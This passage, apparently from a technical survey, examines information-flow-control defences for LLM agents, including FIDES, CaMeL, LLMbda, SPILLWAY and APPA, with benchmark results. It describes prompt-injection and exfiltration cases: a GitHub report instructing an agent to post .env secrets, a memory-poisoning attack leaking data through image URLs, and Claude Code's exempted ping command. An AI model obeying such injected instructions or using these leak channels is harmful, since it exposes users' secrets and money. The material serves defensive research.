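FIDES's task completion rate, averaged over the four applications, was 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent with the same policy checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points higher when both used o1. With o1, the average fell from 84% with no defence to 61% with FIDES. Hiding results accounted for about 6 points of that loss, since FIDES without the checks averaged 78%, and the checks accounted for the other 17.

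A model better than o1 would help more in the workspace and travel applications than in banking and Slack. Many banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, so only 56% of banking tasks and 57% of Slack tasks have a plan that works whatever the data are. FIDES with o1 already completed about that share. In workspace and travel, at least 90% of tasks have such a plan, so model errors probably caused most of the remaining failures. With GPT-4o, for example, the planner confused variable names. It also fetched a list of Slack channels it didn't need, which made the context untrusted.

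The policies worked as intended in Task D. Once the agent had read a file of instructions, it could no longer schedule a payment or update the user's details. An odder case was a request to change the user's password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see the amounts but not the descriptions, which were stored in variables. Without opening the variables, it guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The guess broke no policy, and AgentDojo counted it as a success.

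### Label creep

A taint tracker can determine that the result of `c = a + b` depends only on `a` and `b`. Labels are useful in ordinary software because most operations have a few visible inputs like this. A language model computes each output from its entire context, and its developers can't reliably determine which parts affected the output. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. The result is usually called label creep, but the paper's term is label explosion.

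Suppose an agent handles a morning's office tasks in one session. After it reads a newsletter, every tool call it makes is untrusted. If it then reads a document open to A, B and C, another open to B, C and D, and a third open to C and E, it can send its work only to C, even if the next message has nothing to do with those documents.

Biba saw the same problem in the low-water mark rule. A program could lose the ability to change files it needed just by reading something, and the only remedy was to restart it. An agent can also restart with an empty context, but it then loses the information it has gathered.

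Developers can reduce label creep by giving the model less to read at a time. A quarantined model that receives one email doesn't pick up the labels of the other emails in the mailbox. Finer labels also help, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from. These measures are safe even if the model misbehaves, because they control its input.

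### Estimating what the model used

A more ambitious approach estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the rest. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a smaller part of the context that produces a similar answer, then has the model generate the answer again from that part alone. This gives good grounds for a narrower label because the model doesn't see the other text when it writes the final answer, but hostile text might still affect which part the method selects.

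A related system, RTBAS, relies on either the model's attention (how strongly it draws on each part of its input) or a second model's assessment. Both are estimates, and an attacker would have an incentive to make them wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the problem as open and lists other ideas, such as measuring how much information an output carries about each input, or removing an input to see whether the agent's actions change.

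Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, put estimates like these to the test. Their tool, NeuroTaint, examines the log after an agent has finished, so it can find a flow but can't block it. It looks for three kinds of influence:

- Content may reach a tool call in different words. In one test case, a web page gets the agent to rewrite a confidential patient note as part of a research memo.
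- Untrusted text may change which tool the agent uses. A search result might lead the agent to send its work to an attacker's server, although none of the words in the search result appear in what it sends.
- Text may go into memory in one session and affect an action days later.

For the first kind, NeuroTaint compares the source with the arguments of the tool call, looking for a marker it planted, shared wording or similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it uses another model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the suspect source. For the third kind, it saves labels with the stored text.

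The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, data flows from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. NeuroTaint found 187 of these flows and raised 16 false alarms. A tracker modelled on FIDES did about as well as chance, finding 108 flows and raising 106 false alarms.

The comparison with FIDES is hard to interpret. FIDES assumes that anything in the context may influence the next call, so it should raise many false alarms but miss few flows within a session. On four of the frameworks, the FIDES-style tracker reported nothing, whether or not there was a flow, most likely because it wasn't connected properly. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. The false alarms are more believable, because label creep would produce them. The tracker counts reading a page and then writing a report as a flow, even if nothing from the page ends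 up in the report.

Judging by its own results, NeuroTaint is good enough for auditing but not for use as a security barrier. It missed 6.5% of the flows even with no attacker trying to evade it. Ten of the 13 misses involved repeated rewording or similarly indirect traces, which an attacker who knew the method could create deliberately.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, as Cline's agent did. A hostile report contains instructions to read `.env`, a file that may contain passwords and keys, and post its contents as a public comment.

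1. The tool that fetches the report labels it untrusted and public.
2. The model reads the report and, in the worst case, obeys it and opens the file. The framework allows this.
3. The file's contents are private, so the context becomes private as well as untrusted.
4. The model tries to post the comment. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

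If the report had instead contained an instruction to overwrite a file, the framework would have blocked the write because the file-writing tool can't be called from an untrusted context.

Developers have to supply most of the security information. They label each data source, set limits on each sensitive tool, and decide whether a violation should block the call or ask the user. They also choose a model for the quarantined reading. By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables, so a second model call is needed whenever the agent has to work with their contents.

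Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub's command-line coding agent and servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. For each tool on a server that doesn't provide labels, a developer must describe the structure of the tool's results, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. A tool's existing description can supply cautious defaults, such as treating anything from the open web as untrusted.

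Labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are $\{Alex, Priya\} \cap \{Alex, Marco\} = \{Alex\}$, so it can't send Marco an answer without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could answer him without approval.

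### Who assigns the first label

An error in the first label spreads through the rest of the system. Microsoft warns that Agent Framework treats a tool with no label as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label a web search therefore gets no warning and no protection from anything the search returns. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work, and Microsoft has asked developers which default they would prefer.

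Pasted text is as much of a problem here as in the dual-LLM pattern, because FIDES labels the user's whole message as trusted unless a developer chooses a different label.

Other initial labels are guesses, though often reasonable ones. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. GitHub's server labels files and issues from public repositories untrusted and those from private repositories trusted. This is sensible for code that colleagues wrote, but an employee may have pasted a customer's complaint into a private issue, and the server would label that text trusted too.

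Data can also lose its label when an agent stores it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, which could save facts about the user as memories. A hostile website or document got the app to save an instruction as a memory. In later conversations, the app followed the instruction and sent everything the user wrote to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. Labels could have prevented this only if the app had stored the untrusted label with the memory and restored it each time it used the memory.

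### When a long context is compressed

Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long-running agents periodically compress their context by having a model summarize the earlier conversation, then continue from the summary. Under FIDES's rules, the summary should get the join of the labels of everything it covers. This is safe, but it doesn't reduce label creep. Microsoft is considering letting labels weaken during compression, which would make agents more useful but would need great care.

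Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, show how an agent can lose track of who wrote what when its context is compressed into a summary. They recorded 1,108 automatic compressions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and every time the agent inserted the summary as a user message. A system that trusts user messages by default would then trust everything in the summary, including any text from an attacker.

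Fei and colleagues tested the effect on Progent, a defence that doesn't use FIDES-style labels. In Progent, a model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the permitted tool calls. They had it write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed 41 of 60 follow-up tasks that way and only 7 with one policy per session. In one case, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment, but the summary then lists it as unfinished work, and the next policy permits it.

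After compression, injections that Progent had been blocking succeeded in 31 of 100 cases, compared with 33 for an agent with no defence. When the researchers supplied the summaries as user input, 16 of 30 new policies named the attacker's account or other identifier, but none did when the same summaries were supplied as tool results.

When writing the summaries, stronger models often marked injected instructions as suspicious but rarely marked false data. In one test, the user had named a payee for the rent, and a notice from the attacker stated a different account. Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

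Fei and colleagues fix this by keeping the user's words separate from the summary. The surrounding program attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and carries the message through compression unchanged. The agent still reads the summary, but the model that writes the policy gets only the tagged messages. When they reran 40 attacked cases with this change, the attacker never succeeded. The fix still treats pasted text as the user's own. If the user has left an account number to be filled in from a document, it also can't distinguish a genuine number from a forged one unless the program can verify who wrote the document.

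## What labels miss: information carried by choices

Suppose an agent reads a confidential email and opens a certain website only if the email mentions a merger. Its request to the website contains nothing from the email, so a taint tracker finds no flow. But if the site's owner knows how the agent decides, the visit reveals that the email mentions a merger.

### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

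Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a definition of security that rules out such leaks. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To test this, take any sequence of commands $w$ and delete every command that came from the first group, $G$, which leaves $P_G(w)$. Each user $u$ in the second group must see the same output either way:

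$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![P_G(w)]\!]_u$$

One of their examples is a file that doesn't exist at first. If the commands for creating and changing it don't interfere with a certain user, the system must always tell that user that the file doesn't exist, even after somebody has created it. An "access denied" message would break the rule by revealing that the file exists.

A single program satisfies noninterference if changing its secret inputs never changes its public outputs. The integrity version requires that changing untrusted inputs never changes trusted outputs.

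FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking agent, guarantees a different property called explicit secrecy. Take one particular path that the agent might follow, and let the function $g$ describe what the steps on that path do to the stored data. If two sets of data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, have the same public part (written $=_L$), they must still have the same public part after those steps:

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

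A path that copies a secret into a public message fails this test, but the visit to the website passes because every step on that path does the same thing whatever the secret is. Explicit secrecy does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent having taken that path. FIDES would still block some visits of this kind, because it gives the secret's label to any argument the model writes after reading the secret.

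Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy because they considered noninterference too restrictive. Under noninterference, an agent that had called any tool that might read a secret could then call almost no tool that might change public data. They point out that web browsers and the phone privacy tool TaintDroid make the same compromise.

Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues introduced this property in *Explicit Secrecy* to state precisely what taint trackers achieve. They show that explicit secrecy and noninterference don't imply each other. For example, a program that outputs the secret if it is zero, and otherwise outputs the constant zero, always outputs zero. It satisfies noninterference but fails explicit secrecy, because one of its paths outputs the secret directly. For leaks through a program's choices, though, explicit secrecy is the weaker guarantee.

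### A variable that stays the same

Information that travels through a program's choices is called an implicit flow. The hardest kind to track comes from a branch that the program doesn't take, as in this version of a textbook example from the 1970s:

```python
a = True
b = True
if secret:
    a = False
if a:
    b = False
print(b)
```

The program prints the secret's value, `True` or `False`, without copying the secret anywhere. A simple taint tracker detects only constants. A more careful one also labels any variable the program changes inside a branch that depends on a secret, but it still misses the leak.

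| Step | If the secret is true | If the secret is false |
|---|---|---|
| First `if` | `a` becomes false and gets the label "secret" | The program skips the branch, so `a` stays true and public |
| Second `if` | The program skips the branch, so `b` stays true and public | `a` is public, so `b` becomes false and stays public |
| Output | `True`, labelled public | `False`, labelled public |

Garby and colleagues found this gap in CaMeL. Its interpreter handles the obvious case, in which a program sends an email inside a branch that depends on the user's bank balance. But it raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. A program like the one above can therefore produce a public variable that shows whether the balance exceeds some threshold, then use that variable to decide whether to send an email.

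A known remedy is to halt any program that tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. In the example, the program would halt at the first `if` when the secret is true, so it would never print `True`. But anyone who noticed the halt would still learn the secret.

### What a refusal gives away

Most practical guarantees allow a secret to affect whether a program finishes, but not what it outputs. This property is called termination-insensitive noninterference. The usual defence is that a single run reveals at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

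This is much less reassuring if an attacker can run the program again. In *Multi-run security*, Birgisson and Sabelfeld wrote a program that finishes or hangs depending on one bit of a secret, and the attacker chooses which bit. Jif, a version of Java with information-flow checks, certified the program as secure. A short script ran it repeatedly and extracted about one bit per second on an ordinary desktop computer. At that rate, extracting a 16-digit card number, which holds about 53 bits, would take less than a minute.

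When a program fails, CaMeL can try again, but the loop that manages these retries is outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so each new attempt starts with clean labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and Garby and colleagues point out that a series of attempts could reveal the whole secret. Censoring the error message doesn't fully solve the problem, because the failure itself carries information.

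An ordinary agent loop reports refused tool calls to the model. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to read a salary record and is refused. The agent can infer that the record exists and is protected. If it later tells an outsider this, the message has no secret label, because the refused call returned no data to label. Chinaei's remedy is to log each refusal and treat the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. This blocked the leak in the one scenario that tested it, but it will also flag harmless calls. Chinaei doesn't claim full noninterference, because nobody can see how the model reasons from a refusal to its next action.

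### A small language with a checked proof

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a programming language for agents, to close the gaps they had found in CaMeL. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and every operation passes its inputs' labels to its result.

An LLMbda program can also control its conversations with a model. It can send a prompt, clear the conversation so that the model starts afresh, or fork it to work in a temporary copy that is later discarded. To build a quarantined model, the program forks the conversation, clears the copy, has the model read an untrusted email there, and keeps only the labelled reply. The main conversation never contains the email, so the conversation's label doesn't change. CaMeL and FIDES have this separation built in, whereas an LLMbda programmer decides where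 to use it.

The conversation also has a label, which covers everything the program has sent. Any code the model replies with runs under that label, so code it writes after reading a hostile email can't produce trusted results. LLMbda also halts any program that tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Otherwise a missing message could reveal the secret, just as the unchanged variable did.

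The main theorem is that every LLMbda program satisfies a form of noninterference, including agents that write and run their own code. The guarantee for FIDES covers one fixed agent loop, and CaMeL has no comparable theorem. Garby and colleagues wrote their proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The interpreter in the proof also runs the agents, so a programmer can't introduce a mistake by translating the theory into separate software.

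Such mistakes do occur. The team that studied CaMeL's interpreter found that when a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the result can count as trusted. This requires no elaborate branching, and programs routinely insert values into text.

### What the theorem concedes

The guarantee is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. The theorem compares the probability of each public result under two different secrets, rather than comparing two single runs, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. It assumes that each reply is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the conversation so far.

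Let $\mu(q)$ and $\nu(q)$ be the probabilities of a public result $q$ under the two secrets. Either set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the program never finishes, which includes runs that a policy stops. The theorem says that some third set of probabilities, $\omega$, adds up to at most 1 and satisfies

$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad\text{for every } q$$

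Suppose an agent answers "yes" 90% of the time under one secret and "no" 90% of the time under the other. Then $\omega$ would have to be at least 0.9 for each answer, or 1.8 in total, so the theorem rules this agent out. Now suppose the agent answers "yes" 60% of the time under the first secret and otherwise fails to finish, while under the second it answers "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 40%. Here $\omega$ only has to be 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", so the theorem permits this agent, although a "no" proves the secret is the second one.

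The second agent can leak this much only because it fails so often. If an agent always finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. In general, the difference between them can't exceed the average chance of failure:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q)-\nu(q)| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{fail}_\mu + \text{fail}_\nu\big)$$

For the second agent, both sides equal 0.35.

Garby and colleagues prove the theorem by considering a version of the program that skips every step whose label is too secret for the observer and puts an empty value in its place. This version behaves the same way under either secret and is at least as likely as the real program to produce any given public result, so its probabilities can serve as $\omega$.

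The theorem covers only what a program has produced when it finishes, but real agents act before they finish. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues describe a program that publicly prints increasing numbers and hangs when it reaches the secret number. The last number printed reveals the whole secret, yet standard checking tools accept the program. They also prove that no program of this kind can do much better than trying the possibilities one at a time, which is practical for finding a four-digit PIN but not a long random key.

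LLMbda avoids the issue by treating tools as functions inside the program. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would cover exchanges with outside tools. For now, the theorem only partly covers an agent that sends real emails as it works.

### Testing RANDORI on the banking tasks

To test whether an agent could do useful work under these rules, the team wrote one called RANDORI in LLMbda and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where it has eleven tools for a simulated bank account and a few files. Because its planner retries only on invented data, failed attempts can't reveal anything about the real account. The planner may mark chosen untrusted values as trusted when it writes the program.

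The researchers ran each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack and three times with each of nine attacks, for 48 normal runs and 432 attacked runs per model. RANDORI used three models, for 1,296 attacked runs in all. The researchers also ran CaMeL with two of the models, with its policy checks on and off. Many of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't finish, so the last column counts only completed ones.

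| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 0 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| RANDORI, no exceptions allowed | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 0 of 432 |
| RANDORI, no exceptions allowed | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
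| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Garby and colleagues conclude that RANDORI combines near-perfect security with about the same utility as CaMeL without checks. The utility comparison is rough, because 16 tasks leave margins of error of around 20 percentage points. RANDORI's large lead over CaMeL with checks probably comes from enforcing only some of CaMeL's policies and letting its planner make exceptions, rather than from the theorem. Removing the exceptions lowered its utility by 10 to 12 points.

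The security figures are even less useful for judging the value of label checks. With its checks off, CaMeL still resisted all but 5 of 622 attacks, mostly because of the fixed program and perhaps because the models themselves resisted some. Any system of labels could have prevented at most those 5. The attacks are also orders to do things like move money, so they don't test whether an agent leaks secrets through its choices.

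Both successful attacks on RANDORI were repeats of the same case, a version of Task D in which the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner had marked the file's contents as trusted so that the agent could do the task. RANDORI blocks the attack if it allows no exceptions, but then it also can't use a file's contents to pay a genuine bill.

### Who writes the program

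Whether one bit per run matters depends partly on the secret. One bit reveals very little of a password, but it can reveal whether a patient has a certain disease or whether a company is about to bid for a rival. It also depends on how often the agent runs. An agent that checks a mailbox every morning gives an attacker one chance a day, while an agent that answers messages automatically might give thousands.

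Who wrote the program matters at least as much. Russo, Sabelfeld and Li (2009), in *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code*, argue that implicit flows are often harmless in code whose author isn't trying to leak anything, because such code rarely contains an efficient way to extract a secret. A hostile author can build one. Bay and Askarov, in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, make a similar distinction for leaks through termination, requiring the stronger guarantee for untrusted code and accepting the weaker one for trusted code.

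Ordinary software provides some evidence for this. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) examined 56 programs with known security problems. Only five contained flows from branches that the program didn't take, and tracking those flows revealed no problem that simpler methods had missed. Tracking implicit flows of all kinds made label creep more than 40% worse. Plain taint tracking was enough for most of the programs. The exceptions were some browser scripts that collect information such as which sites a visitor has been to, and whoever wrote them may well have wanted the leak. The sample was small, and the researchers don't present it as representative.

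CaMeL's programs mostly resemble the harmless kind, because an attacker whose text never reaches the planner can't easily add a leaky branch to them. The gaps that Garby and colleagues found would matter more if the user pasted hostile text into the request, or if the developer didn't trust the planner.

FIDES is more exposed to this problem because its planner can open a variable and read untrusted text, which may let an attacker steer the agent's choices. After the planner reads such text, FIDES blocks consequential actions, but the agent may still be able to use tools that the developer considered harmless, and its choice among them could leak a secret.

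The stronger theorem probably adds little protection currently for someone whose agent pays bills and sorts mail. Forging an invoice is much easier than extracting a secret bit by bit, and noninterference doesn't help a user who has asked the agent to trust the invoice. Such a user gains more from the checked interpreter, since a labelling mistake like the one with inserted text could let an ordinary attack through. The theorem is more useful to a hospital or bank that runs agents automatically on confidential records, especially if outsiders can trigger many runs.

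Strict noninterference would forbid some ordinary tasks. If a stranger asks whether the user is free on Tuesday, a truthful answer reveals one bit of information from the user's private calendar, so the agent could send it only under an exception to the rule.

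## Controlled exceptions: restricted answers, cleaning and human approval

Strict integrity rules also forbid some ordinary tasks. If only trusted data may influence a consequential action, Task C is impossible, because an outsider's email could never lead to a calendar entry. Practical systems therefore allow exceptions.

Endorsement treats chosen untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, such as letting a meeting request create an event. Declassification releases chosen secret data, such as whether the user is free on Tuesday. In 2001 Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers described robust declassification, which requires that an attacker not be able to trigger a release.

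Costa and colleagues enforced a form of this in FIDES. Its email policy allows a message from a trusted context even if the recipient isn't a permitted reader. Once a stranger's email has entered the context, the policy blocks such a message because the stranger may have caused it.

One endorsement can let an attacker make others. In LLMbda, Garby and colleagues' language for agents, an endorsement has no effect in code derived from untrusted text, because its result can't be more trusted than the code that produced it. But if a program endorses a hostile email and then has a model write code based on it, the new code counts as trusted, so any endorsement the attacker gets into it will work. Garby and colleagues suggest permanently marking each endorsed value and refusing to endorse a marked value again, but they haven't formally worked out what this achieves. They do prove that endorsement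 can't weaken LLMbda's protection of secrets, however carelessly a program uses it.

### Yes, no, or one of a list

In Task C, the planner only has to know whether one of the emails asks for a meeting. FIDES therefore lets the planner specify the form of the quarantined model's answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. The software that runs the model prevents any output that doesn't fit. The label on the answer records its type as well as its integrity and confidentiality, and FIDES orders the types by how much information they can carry:

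$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum} \sqsubseteq \text{string}$$

Here "bool" is a yes or no, "enum" is an item from a fixed list, and "string" is free text. Task C then runs like this:

1. The planner fetches the three emails. Their text goes into a variable, so the context stays trusted.
2. The planner has the quarantined model answer whether any email asks for a meeting. The answer goes into another variable, labelled as an untrusted yes or no.
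3. The planner opens that variable. Its context now contains untrusted data, but only a yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and guests into a third variable, which the planner leaves closed.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the third variable. The policy allows this because a yes or no is the only untrusted data the planner has seen.

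The details of the meeting still come from the email, so the calendar policy has to accept untrusted arguments.

A yes or no gives the attacker at most one bit of influence, and an item from a list of $n$ gives at most $\log_2 n$ bits. If the planner could choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email, that would be about 1.6 bits. Over $k$ questions with $n_1, \dots, n_k$ possible answers, the total is at most

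$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log_2 n_i$$

An attacker's influence through restricted answers can add up quickly. If a planner asks for an account number one digit at a time, it gets a harmless-looking answer from a list of ten for each digit. After 16 questions, the attacker has had about 53 bits of influence, enough to spell out any 16-digit number. The labels in FIDES don't record the total, because combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. A developer who wanted to limit the total would have to count the questions separately.

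To endorse an answer from a fixed list in LLMbda, Garby and colleagues endorse a copy of the answer, compare the copy with the list, and return it only if it matches. Any other answer stays untrusted. Checking the original answer first and then endorsing it fails, because the check depends on untrusted data, so everything in the branch that follows the check counts as untrusted too.

Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the AgentDojo experiment with FIDES because most of the tasks didn't need them, so the results don't show how well restricted answers work.

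### When one bit decides a payment

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a builder £8,000 once the builder's email confirms that the work is finished. The user has supplied the amount and the account number, so the agent needs only a yes or no from the email. A dishonest builder can get the money early by falsely saying the work is finished, even if the email contains no instructions to the agent.

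Measured in bits, the builder has no more influence than the stranger in Task C, who can at worst add a false calendar entry. But bits measure only how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, not how bad the worst one is. The argument for restricted answers in FIDES is only that a yes or no is very unlikely to carry an injection that takes over the planner, which seems sound. To judge the possible harm, a developer has to consider what would happen if an attacker had picked each permitted answer. Both answers are tolerable for the calendar, but in the builder's case the agent should probably respond to a "yes" by asking the user rather than making a payment.

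Restricted answers also don't suit values that can't be listed in advance. The banking agent that Garby and colleagues tested endorses account numbers and amounts it finds in files, and their fixed-list function would reject most of them.

### Admitting an address but not an instruction

Tool results often put addresses and account numbers in their own fields. An email tool usually returns the sender's address separately from the body, and a banking tool does the same for the recipient of a past payment. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses these fields to decide where an agent may send things.

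1. Before the model reads a tool result, fixed rules delete text that looks like an injection, such as a forged user message or a notice that a payee's account number has changed. The software keeps a copy of what it deleted.
2. When the model proposes an action, ordinary software checks the destination. It allows one that the user typed, or one that came from a suitable field and doesn't also appear in free text. Some extra rules cover cases such as a contact the user has described but not named exactly.
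3. If this check refuses a call, a separate model may restore it, but only if the destination isn't in the deleted text. That model must find both that the user's request implies this recipient and that the user asked for this action.

The agent can therefore reply to an email's sender, but it normally can't send a message to an address in the email's body. If the user has asked the agent to send a report to an address in the meeting notes, step 3 may allow it.

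Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen3 models, none of them recent. None of the 2,847 standard attacks sent anything to an attacker's target, compared with an average attack success rate of 30.5% for undefended agents. Average utility fell slightly without an attack, from 54.0% to 52.2%. It rose from 41.7% to 47.4% under attack, because an agent that never reads the injection is less likely to abandon the user's task. SPILLWAY added less than one model call per task.

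On one of the Qwen3 models, the destination check stopped every attack without any deletion. Rewording does little to help an attacker get past this check, because it can't move an address from the body of an email into the sender field. Deletion rules are easier to evade, and some of them match AgentDojo's own attack template, so the result of zero successful attacks would be less impressive if it depended on them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* advises developers to reject input that fails a clear test rather than try to clean it.

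The reviewing model is the weaker part. Without the deleted text to restrain it, it approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, as in Task D. SPILLWAY held up well against attacks that other researchers had optimised by machine, but nobody had optimised those attacks against SPILLWAY. One set succeeded 56.8% of the time against an undefended agent and 0.6% of the time on average against SPILLWAY. The guarantee covers only destinations, so an attacker may still be able to corrupt a message that goes to the right person.

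### Reading in a separate branch

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) adds restricted answers to an ordinary agent loop. When the agent has to read something untrusted, it can start a child branch, a copy of the conversation that continues separately. The main agent first fixes the form of the answer, which can include a yes or no, a number within set limits or an item from a list, but no free text. The child then reads the untrusted content and returns its answer, and the software discards the rest of the child's conversation. In one example, a support agent gets back a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component.

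The child starts with the main agent's label. If it started with a clean label, the agent could carry secrets into the branch and bring them out with no restrictions. Discarding a branch doesn't undo actions the child has already taken, such as sending an email.

A hijacked child agent can still return a false answer in the required format, such as a low severity rating for a critical fault. Kravchenko and colleagues treat answers in this format as untrusted unless the developer decides to trust them.

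APPA checks each tool call before it runs and checks the result before the model reads it. The first check is necessary for tools that both read and send data. One tool in the APPA tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check based only on what the agent has already read would allow this call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger. APPA also applies the label that the tool's description declares for the ledger, so it blocks the email before it is sent. If a tool has no label, APPA treats its output as unknown and blocks any sensitive action that depends on it, unless a registered check can establish the label. This is a safer default than the one in Microsoft's Agent Framework, which treats the output of unlabelled tools as trusted.

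When APPA blocks a call, it searches for a permitted way to continue, such as finishing an earlier step, moving the reading into a child branch or getting approval. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 long office tasks, the agent completed 88% to 90% of its runs, depending on which of three models it used, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. Half of those runs used a prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in data. With one of the models, the completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches, and to 35% without the search for permitted ways to continue. No attack succeeded in either case, so the exceptions made the agent more useful without weakening its defence against the attacks in this test.

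Kravchenko and colleagues also report far better results than for FIDES, but they wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exactly who may receive a document. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a well-configured FIDES would perform.

### Asking the user

If no rule covers a case, the agent can ask the user for approval. Many agents do this before almost any consequential action. For instance, GitHub Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code can read freely but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

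A common worry is approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them. It seems likely, but there is little evidence from agents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2011 and 2016, well before agents like these existed, and counts requests rather than studying how people respond to them.

Approval can also fail because the agent never asks for it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a hostile ticket in the issue tracker Jira made the code editor Cursor leak secrets, but only if the developer had turned off confirmations. Anthropic's Claude Code did ask before running many commands that could send data out, but its designers had exempted `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read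 secret keys and send them to an attacker as part of the address to ping.

Kolluri and colleagues tried to reduce the number of requests for human approval with PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies so that it can avoid plans that would break the policies. The table gives results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Request counts are totals across all the tasks each agent completed.

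| Agent | Approval requests | Tasks completed without any request |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approval requests and FIDES 36.8, though PRUDENTIA also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). No people took part in these tests. The researchers assumed that the user would approve every request in a completed task and catch every action an attacker caused. The numbers therefore measure how often an agent would interrupt a user, but not whether the interruptions would keep the user safe.

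PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can endorse the email once, whereas an ordinary system would ask for approval ten times. But that one decision is riskier. If an attacker has added an eleventh item, the user has to spot it while reading the email, because the agent won't ask again before acting on it. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users declassify data in the same way because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, though the same could be said of many endorsements.

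In APPA, by contrast, an approval covers one exact call and changes no labels, so nobody can reuse it for a different recipient or amount. The approver can be a person, a set of rules or another model, within limits the developer sets in advance. Approving each call separately is safer for a large payment but would be tedious for a to-do list.

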